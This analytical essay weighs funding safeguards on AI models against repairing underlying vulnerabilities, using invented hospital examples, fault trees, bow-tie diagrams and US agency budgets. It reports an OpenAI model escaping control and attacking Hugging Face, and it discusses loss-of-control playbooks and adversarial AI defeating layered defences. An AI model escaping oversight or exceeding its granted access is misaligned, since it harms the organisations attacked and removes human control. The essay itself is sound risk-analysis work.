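Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's hospitals face ten triggers in the first year, two from AI and eight from other sources. AI triggers double each year, and the others stay at eight. Each trigger has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. The government can afford only one of two measures. Safeguards would halve the number of AI triggers, while repairs would cut every trigger's chance of becoming a catastrophe by 30 percent.

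| | AI's share of triggers | Annual risk with neither measure | With safeguards | With repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| In three years | 67% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| In four years | 80% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

A minister who overstates AI's role today, believing it supplies eight of the ten triggers, will choose safeguards and leave a risk of 0.9 percent, when repairs would have left 0.7 percent. If a successor in four years still relies on today's true figure of 20 percent, the government will choose repairs and leave a risk of 2.8 percent, when safeguards would have left 2.4 percent. This second mistake is easy to make because the weakness in the hospitals' software stays the same while the triggers change.

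Many wrong estimates don't change which protection gets funded, though. In this example, safeguards become the better choice only when AI accounts for more than 60 percent of the triggers. A minister who put AI's share at 40 percent today, twice the true figure, would still choose repairs. So showing that someone misjudged AI's share isn't enough to show that they funded the wrong protection.

### Blaming the climate

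Climate researchers have been arguing about a similar problem for years. Raju, Boyd and Otto (2022) argue in *Stop blaming the climate for disasters* that a flood or heatwave becomes a disaster only when it hits vulnerable people. Much of that vulnerability comes from human decisions, such as where a city allows building. Blaming the climate hides those decisions and gives the people who made them an excuse.

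Friederike Otto pioneered event attribution and helped to reconcile the two studies of the Russian heatwave, so Otto has no obvious reason to play down warming. But in AFP's *Don't just blame climate change for weather disasters* (2022), Otto said that warming alone could not explain the rising toll of heatwaves and hurricanes. Otto disliked the phrase "natural disaster" because it "turns the attention away from the agency that we have as humans". Yale Environment 360's *It's Not Just Climate* (2022) reported that a growing number of scientists were giving similar warnings about poor policy and planning.

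Raju and colleagues' paper is a two-page comment on how disasters come about. It supports the claim that people misattribute disasters, but it is not a study of budgets and cannot show that misattribution changes which protections get funded.

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005 and killed nearly 1,400 people. The recovery effort concentrated on the broken levees and produced a $14.5 billion flood control system, according to an essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay argues that depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the harm, and concludes that attention to the levees alone gave a limited view of what needed fixing.

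After Katrina, the money does seem to have followed the diagnosis. But the storm was the trigger, and the weak levees were a vulnerability. Katrina therefore shows that focusing on one vulnerability can draw attention from others. It doesn't show that focusing on a trigger has the same effect. It also doesn't show that the levees were a bad purchase. When Hurricane Ida struck in 2021, the new defences kept the sea out of New Orleans, though the city lost power. To prove that the money was misallocated, someone would have to show that spending part of the $14.5 billion on the power grid or public services would have saved more lives.

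There are good objections to the whole argument. Estimates of warming's contribution help governments weigh the costs and benefits of cutting emissions, and help planners identify which hazards are becoming more common. A city that considers only its neglected drains may rebuild them for past rainfall. Relying on an out-of-date estimate of AI's share of the triggers would be the same error.

AI also differs from hurricanes in how much control people have over the trigger. Local officials cannot stop a hurricane, and their city's emissions barely affect the next one, so they can do little except reduce vulnerability. An AI developer, however, can withhold a dangerous model. Measures aimed at the trigger therefore deserve more attention for AI than for storms, as long as attackers have no good substitute for that model.

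### Who gains from each explanation?

| Who | Gain from blaming AI | Gain from blaming an old weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Their models look powerful, and their skill in testing them becomes more valuable | Somebody else has to pay for the repairs |
| Government agencies | A new threat justifies a bigger role | Old equipment justifies a modernisation budget |
| Security vendors | Customers want defences against AI | Customers want audits and help with patching |
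| Organisations explaining a failure | The attack sounds too novel for anyone to have stopped | Suspicion moves away from any AI they use or sell |

Each of these groups could gain from either explanation. A speaker's stake in the answer is a reason to check their claim, but it doesn't show whether they overestimate or underestimate AI's part.

In the flight grounding, for example, a failing old network was a better argument for Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's $50 billion request than a malfunctioning AI tool would have been. But the published evidence also pointed to the network, so the convenient explanation was probably correct.

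The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes an incentive that even honest companies can have. Risk management at large AI companies tends to become a matter of testing models and filtering outputs because that work fits their existing routines and technical staff. The essay cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that a company's habits can screen out the information about risk that a regulation is meant to uncover.

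One work it criticizes is the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which compares scenarios that differ only in the model and its safeguards. A developer who uses this safety case will learn whether a safeguard saves lives, but not whether spending the same money on a vaccine stockpile would save more.

Other scholars cited in the essay think governments have to rely on developers, because the companies have more expertise and resources. Developers also control their own models but not hospitals' software, so a company that spends its whole safety budget on its models may be doing the part of the work it can do. This becomes a problem if governments, which can act on both, copy the company's priorities.

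People who want less regulation make a similar complaint. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues that policymakers should establish where a risk attaches before they choose a remedy, because once they treat AI as a single thing, "any risk can justify sweeping oversight". Stout would still consider identity checks for users of the most sensitive capabilities, which is a measure aimed at the trigger. Stout also wants defensive AI tools to spread widely, which would help with old weaknesses. The essay gives no figures on spending.

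### A cut with a different cause

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is one place to check whether alarm about AI is drawing public money away from repairs in the United States. CISA helps other federal agencies, and the operators of power grids, water systems and other essential services, defend their networks.

CISA's funding has fallen. The administration asked for $2.49 billion for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. How large a cut that is depends on the baseline used for comparison, as does a model's marginal risk.

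| The 2027 request compared with | Difference |
|---|---|
| The administration's request for 2026 | $109 million more |
| The spending bill for 2026 | About $118 million less |
| Funding in 2025 | $386 million less |
| The basis used in headlines | $707 million less |

The comparisons with the 2026 request and with 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the 2026 bill at $268 million below 2025, and the 2027 request is another $118 million lower. The largest figure comes from *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*, published by AFCEA's Signal Media. *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) also described a further cut of $700 million and said it could mean 900 more layoffs. A cut of that size is nearly twice the total reduction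 of $386 million since 2025, so it must have been calculated on a different basis.

Even the $109 million increase is partly an accounting change. The request includes $44 million for research, up from nothing in the 2026 request, mainly because the administration wants to move existing research to CISA from another office.

CISA's staff shrank faster than its budget. The 2026 bill gave the agency about 9 percent less than it had in 2025, but it had lost almost 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, according to Greig (2026) in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. McKay (2026) reports in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that the agency stopped offering six kinds of free security assessment to infrastructure operators in late August 2026. CISA said it was removing redundant services. James Lewis, a cyber policy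 researcher, told McKay that many water utilities have about 12 employees, one of whom "does cybersecurity in his spare time".

Although this large loss of vulnerability-side work comes during growing alarm about AI, neither the administration nor its critics attribute it to AI. The Office of Management and Budget says that the 2027 budget restores CISA to its "original mission" of securing cyberspace and protecting critical infrastructure. Critics point to the 2020 election, after which President Trump fired the agency's founding director, Chris Krebs, for publicly affirming that the vote was secure. Lewis thinks that Trump blamed the agency for his loss. Under either explanation, the cut is not an example of AI crowding out repairs.

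The same department's spending on biological threats is even harder to compare because the 2026 spending act broke up the department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction and spread its programmes among several agencies. The emergency management agency received an $84 million biological support programme, while a national centre that monitors biological threats went to another part of the department. The 2027 request would instead put much of this work into a new office at CISA. Year-to-year changes in one agency's budget lines would therefore mostly reflect the reorganisation.

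### Money for testing AI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, works on the trigger side by testing advanced AI models. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop.

That may change. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill in June to authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out the AI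 readiness tasks the government has given it. It puts the centre's current operating budget at $15 million, presumably counting money beyond the $10 million from Congress.

CAISI's budget is much too small to explain the cut to CISA's. Closing CAISI would have saved less than 4 percent of the $268 million that CISA lost between 2025 and the 2026 bill. Congress also funds the two agencies through separate spending bills, so money saved on one does not automatically go to the other.

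Spending on AI could still displace other protections elsewhere. A foundation with a fixed budget for preventing catastrophes might well cut its biosecurity grants to pay for AI research, and a company might move engineers from patching to testing models. But flat funding for CAISI is some evidence against the idea that fear of AI reliably brings in public money.

### When fear of AI pays for repairs

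In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. The model was unreleased and had been loose on the internet for four days, according to Raw Story's *Republicans scramble to rescue security agency after gutting it to appease Trump* (2026).

People had unusually good reason to blame AI for this incident, but lawmakers used it to argue for both kinds of spending. Obernolte told a hearing that it "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". Raw Story, citing Politico, reported that a growing number of Republicans now wanted CISA to rehire staff and recover its funding. They included Representative Morgan Luttrell, who had previously voted to stop the agency from paying its director's salary.

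Blaming AI does not commit anyone to remedies that target AI. Fear of AI is also a reason to strengthen protections that work against other triggers, and some politicians who had taken little interest in those protections seem to have noticed them because of AI.

The change of heart is easier to establish than its effect. CISA had already announced plans to hire 300 people by March, and Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) welcomed a plan to rehire 600 in June, so the July disclosure cannot have caused either. The agency also did not need a bigger budget to start hiring, because it had fewer staff at the end of March than even the reduced 2027 request would fund. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told McKay that the new hiring was "not durable" while the administration was proposing deeper cuts. Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget, and a temporary measure funds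 the government until 11 December.

Companies provide clearer examples, such as Project Glasswing, Bank of America's extra contractors and the two AI companies' earlier switch to new cryptography. In each case AI was the reason for the spending, and the repairs also protect against attackers who don't use AI. The $100 million in Glasswing credits overstates Anthropic's net cost, though, because credits for its own model cost it less than their face value and may win it customers.

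### Nobody has measured the alternative

Showing that a different allocation would have left less risk requires knowing how much risk each use of the money removes, and nobody knows that for most of these programmes. In August 2026, Representative Bennie Thompson and several other Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the staff cuts had affected CISA. Greig reports that they wrote that little was known about the effects or about how the agency had replaced the knowledge it lost.

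If the effect of losing a third of an agency's staff is unknown, the effect of moving $10 million from testing AI models to patching water utilities is even more uncertain. Forecasts don't resolve this uncertainty either. The biosecurity experts' forecast combined safeguards on AI models with DNA screening, so a funder could not use it to choose between them.

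## How should a threat model separate the two, and which measures follow?

Nobody knows how much risk most protections remove, so a government that funds them must rely on estimates. A threat model, which describes how a particular harm could happen, makes those estimates easier to check and compare.

To separate AI from the weaknesses it exploits, it is better to start a threat model with the harm. Many start with an AI system and what it can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that a capability score is only an input to an estimate of risk, because the harm also depends on the attackers, their targets and the steps in between. Starting with AI also tends to leave out triggers that don't involve it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI began with 560 possible combinations of attacker,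 target and type of attack, and narrowed them down partly by looking for those in which language models would help most. That is a sensible way to study what AI changes, but the list would exaggerate AI's share of all attacks.

### Seven steps

An invented example shows how this could work for a country's hospitals.

1. Define the harm, including its size. Here it is a computer failure that closes most of the hospitals for at least a week.
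2. List the vulnerabilities it needs. The hospitals share a network, so 40 percent of local failures spread to the rest. When that happens, the backups fail 25 percent of the time. Each trigger therefore has a 10 percent chance of causing the catastrophe (0.4 × 0.25).
3. List every trigger that could act on those vulnerabilities, with its rate. AI-assisted attacks come at 0.02 a year, attacks without AI at 0.05, faulty updates at 0.02 and power failures at 0.01.
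4. State the baseline and the year. The comparison here is with the same country in 2027 if attackers had no AI.
5. Estimate the risk with and without AI, allowing for what people would do instead.
6. Estimate the risk with and without each vulnerability.
7. Report the effect of removing AI and the effect of removing each vulnerability, with ranges, instead of a single share of blame.

The triggers add up to 0.10 a year, so the catastrophe comes at a rate of 0.010 a year, or about once a century. Steps 5 and 6 give these results:

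| Change | Catastrophes a year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | – |
| Attackers have no AI, and none finds another way | 0.008 | 20% |
| Attackers have no AI, but half find another way | 0.009 | 10% |
| Separate networks, so that 10% of failures spread | 0.0025 | 75% |
| Better backups, which fail 5% of the time | 0.002 | 80% |

These single figures look more certain than they are. Suppose the rate of AI-assisted attacks is between 0.005 and 0.06 a year, and up to half of the attackers would attack without AI if they couldn't use it. Taking AI away from attackers would then reduce the risk by 3 to 43 percent. If the new backups fail between 2.5 and 10 percent of the time, they would reduce the risk by 60 to 90 percent. These two ranges are much more useful to a minister than the claim that "AI causes 20 percent of the risk".

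How cautious the estimates must be depends on their use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, suggests that a limit on total risk may need estimates from the upper end of the range, while rougher estimates may be enough to decide which protection comes first. Raman and colleagues recommend collecting more data whenever the range overlaps the limit.

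Step 4 is getting harder. As attackers build AI into their work in ways outsiders can't see, researchers will have fewer attacks they can safely treat as free of AI. Jackson and colleagues think researchers may eventually be able to measure AI's effect only through trials with recruited participants, like the one with 153 novices.

The list of triggers in step 3 will also be incomplete. Risk models often include a "leak" term for unlisted causes, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity. A comparison between AI and other triggers should keep the term. If unlisted triggers without AI occurred at a rate of 0.02 a year and acted on the same network and backups, the total rate would rise to 0.012 and AI's share would fall from 20 to 17 percent.

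However, adding more detail doesn't always help, and one reason to keep the model small is that each new estimate may be related to all the others. Five estimates form ten pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. Most current models ignore these relationships, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

Modellers can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting false estimates among the real ones. SaferAI gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The test covered only one reviewer in one field, but other modellers could easily repeat it.

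### Fault trees and bow-ties

Safety engineers already have diagrams for most of these steps. A fault tree starts with the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough. For the hospitals, the top event occurs only if there is a trigger AND a failure that spreads AND backups that don't work. The trigger can be an AI-assisted attack OR an attack without AI OR a faulty update OR a power failure.

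Engineers then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that produce the top event. These closely resemble the sufficient causes in Rothman and Greenland's model of disease. The hospital tree has four, one for each trigger. AI appears in one, while the shared network and the weak backups appear in all four, so repairing either weakness obstructs every route to the catastrophe. How often each trigger occurs also matters. If AI-assisted attacks were ten times as common as all the other triggers together, the one set that contains AI would account for most of the risk.

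An event tree works forwards from one initiating event, such as a faulty update, and branches at each safety measure according to whether the measure works. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

A bow-tie diagram puts a critical event, such as the failure of the whole hospital network, in the middle, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. Safeguards on AI models belong on the left, on one of its four branches. Backups belong on the right, because they help whichever branch led to the failure. The two sides do not match triggers and vulnerabilities exactly. The shared network is a vulnerability, but it belongs on the left because it is one of the causes of the failure.

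Safety engineers have traditionally drawn trees of accidental faults, while security engineers have drawn separate trees of attacks. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) combines the two in one diagram. This is useful here because separate diagrams can hide that the same backups protect against both a hacker and a bad update.

Bow-ties are quick to draw, but *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) warns that they tend to oversimplify. It adds that companies would need to guard some of them closely, because a diagram of weaknesses is useful to attackers. *ReSonAte* (2021), which uses bow-ties for self-driving vehicles, notes that they cannot show complex interactions between events. For example, the AI boom would be hard to draw because it may both cause a market fall and create the debts that make the fall dangerous.

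### Choosing between two budgets

No realistic budget would take AI away from every attacker or make the backups perfect. Suppose instead that the same budget could either halve the number of AI-assisted attacks or improve the backups enough to cut each trigger's chance of becoming a catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent.

| Spending | Triggers a year | Chance that each becomes a catastrophe | Catastrophes a year |
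|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 10% | 0.010 |
| Halve AI-assisted attacks | 0.09 | 10% | 0.009 |
| Improve the backups | 0.10 | 8% | 0.008 |
| Both | 0.09 | 8% | 0.0072 |

Improving the backups is more effective than halving the attacks, since it prevents 0.002 catastrophes a year instead of 0.001. Doing both prevents 0.0028 rather than 0.003, because the two measures overlap on 0.0002 catastrophes that either would prevent alone. This overlap comes from the 0.01 attacks a year that the safeguards stop, 2 percent of which would have defeated the old backups but not the new ones.

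The better measure depends on AI's share of the triggers, s. Safeguards that halve the AI-assisted attacks reduce the total risk by s ÷ 2. Improving the backups reduces it by a fifth, whatever the trigger. Safeguards are therefore better when AI supplies more than 40 percent of the triggers. In general, the threshold is the proportion of risk that the repair removes divided by the proportion of AI triggers that the safeguards remove. The same rule gives the 60 percent threshold in the earlier hospital example (30 ÷ 50).

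With the other triggers fixed at 0.08 a year, AI-assisted attacks would reach the 40 percent threshold at about 0.053 a year, 2.7 times the present rate. If their rate doubled every year, they would reach the threshold in less than 18 months.

The threshold rises if attackers adapt. If half of the attackers who lost access to AI found another way, the safeguards would remove only a quarter of the AI-assisted attacks, and the threshold would be 80 percent. If AI-assisted attacks are more likely than other triggers to become catastrophes, the 40 percent threshold applies to AI's share of the catastrophes, not its share of the triggers. Suppose AI supplied a fifth of the triggers, and each of these had a 30 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, compared with 10 percent for the rest. AI would then account for 43 percent of the catastrophes, and safeguards would be slightly better than backups.

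The total rate of triggers does not affect the choice between the measures. If every trigger were ten times as common, both measures would save ten times as much, and the backups would still be better. Two teams could therefore disagree greatly about the annual damage and still recommend the same spending, which is why Jackson and colleagues think that agreement between models on the ranking of measures may matter more than the accuracy of their totals.

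### Should the money be split?

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply similar arithmetic to human extinction. They describe three layers of defence: prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability that a danger causes extinction is the product of its chances of getting past each layer. Halving any one of those chances halves the probability of extinction, so they advise comparing proportional reductions instead of percentage points.

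They conclude that a large enough budget should usually go to all three layers, because the cheapest improvements in each one run out. In the hospital example, suppose the government can afford two of the equal budgets. Spending one on each measure would bring the rate of catastrophe to 0.0072 a year. If a second round of spending on backups cut the chance of catastrophe by another fifth, to 6.4 percent, the rate would fall to 0.0064, and both budgets should go to backups. If the second round only cut the chance to 7.5 percent, the rate would be 0.0075, and it would be better to fund both measures.

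An exception is a layer that nobody can improve much. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, a global catastrophe is almost certain, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead of on the response layer between them. They acknowledge that their formula leaves out interactions between layers. For example, travel restrictions slow a pandemic's spread but might also delay research on a treatment.

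### The case for repairing weaknesses

Better backups would help with a trigger nobody had thought of, while safeguards on AI models would help only if the trigger involved those models. This advantage is hard to include in the calculation because it depends on the leak term, but it may be the strongest reason to favour repairs.

Control over AI models may also weaken with time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers release models without safeguards, and users can remove the safeguards from others. A measure that restricts a dangerous capability today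 may therefore restrict only the most careful developers in a few years, and it can also block good uses.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend combining such restrictions with "adaptation", which means reducing the harm from whatever AI capabilities are already in circulation. They divide it into three kinds of measure, which they illustrate with a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fake emails to a company's staff:

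- Avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt or less attractive, for instance by keeping staff contact details private.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files.
- Remedy reduces the damage from a success, for instance by having planted misleading documents among the real ones.

Adaptation includes credible threats of punishment as well as repairs to vulnerabilities. These threats make attacks rarer whatever tools the attackers use, so a government choosing between AI safeguards and software repairs should consider them too.

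People can also make a model more dangerous after its release, for example by combining it with sensitive biological data. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that measures in the physical supply chain can still work in that case, because someone who has improved a model must also obtain the materials.

Stronger defences might let a society benefit from AI that would otherwise be too dangerous. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the risk an open model creates depends on its capabilities, its possible misusers and the setting of its release, while the amount of risk that is acceptable depends on society's resilience. By this reasoning, a country that screened every DNA order could accept a more capable open model than a country that screened none. But a downloadable model crosses borders immediately, so developers would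 have to consider the least prepared countries as well as their own. Companies might also treat other people's preparations as permission to take more risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says preparation "must reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern the models themselves.

### The case for blocking triggers

A company can decide to withhold a model in a day, but thousands of hospitals may need years to rebuild their networks. Even if rebuilding is better in the long run, withholding the model can protect the hospitals until the work is finished.

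As long as attackers have no good substitute for the most capable models, a government may need to persuade or regulate only the few companies that build them, while repairs require every hospital, bank and water company to act.

One decision about a model can also protect several domains at once. Suppose that banks and power grids face the same rates as the hospitals in the example, and that the first budget halves AI-assisted attacks on all three. It then prevents 0.003 catastrophes a year, more than the 0.002 that the second budget prevents by improving the hospitals' backups. The threshold for AI's share of the triggers falls from 40 to about 13 percent. This wider protection comes from measures that cover a whole model, such as withholding it or protecting it from theft, and not from narrower ones such as a filter that blocks questions about biological viruses, which would not protect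 a bank.

Some weaknesses have no good repair. Nobody can update the human immune system in advance against every possible virus. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that even if public institutions have far more computing power than attackers, using AI to design and release a biological weapon may be much easier than using it to produce and distribute a vaccine. Cryptography has a similar problem, because the switch to new algorithms will protect future messages but not encrypted data that an attacker has already copied. Withholding the methods that Anthropic and OpenAI discovered is one of the few ways to protect those copies for now.

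AI developers can also reduce some vulnerabilities themselves. When the danger is that an AI system escapes human control, the vulnerability is largely the access that people have given it, which the companies that develop and deploy the system can restrict. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone will eliminate the triggers completely, because even a system with exactly the aims its makers intended could malfunction. They recommend giving each system only the permissions it needs for its task and limiting the tools it can use. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. Companies that deploy agents make society more vulnerable, but they can also design the agents so that other people can respond more easily when they fail.

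### A system that searches for weaknesses

The calculations so far assume that the list of weaknesses is fixed and that triggers have a constant chance of getting through. An AI system that searches for new weaknesses fits neither assumption.

Suppose a company has ten weak points, each of which would let a trigger through 10 percent of the time. A faulty update affects one of them at random, so repairing five of the ten halves the chance that it gets through, from 10 to 5 percent. An attacker who can try all ten succeeds 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^10), and still succeeds 41 percent of the time after the same five repairs. If the attacker can also find five new weak points of the same kind, the success rate returns to 65 percent.

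*Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) argues that engineers should analyse adversaries differently from accidents, by considering what is possible as well as how often it happens. It also argues that no single method will reveal all of a system's vulnerabilities. Jackson and colleagues add that most risk models, including SaferAI's, leave out how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Modellers could simulate both sides or replace the model frequently, but the workshop's participants feared the field had too few resources to keep up.

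A capable opponent also weakens the case for relying on several layers of defence. Suppose each of three layers stops 90 percent of ordinary disasters, so that one in 1,000 gets through all three. If the first layer also stops 90 percent of an AI system's attempts, but each later layer stops only half of those that reach it, one in 40 gets through. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that an agent trying to kill everyone may anticipate people's survival plans. Strengthening the later layers could then achieve little, which is a reason to put more effort into stopping anyone from building or releasing such a system before they can control it.

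*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expects frontier AI to cause some incidents even with safeguards in place, and treats the ability to absorb them and recover as a final part of managing the risk. At least against less capable attackers, some protections work even if nobody knows how the attack began. In 2015, for example, Ukrainian crews could switch the power back on by hand regardless of which flaw the intruders had used. Offline backups and separate networks have the same advantage.

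Modellers can test for this by adding a scenario in which an attacker has already got in through a weakness that isn't on the list. They then estimate how far the damage would spread and how long recovery would take.
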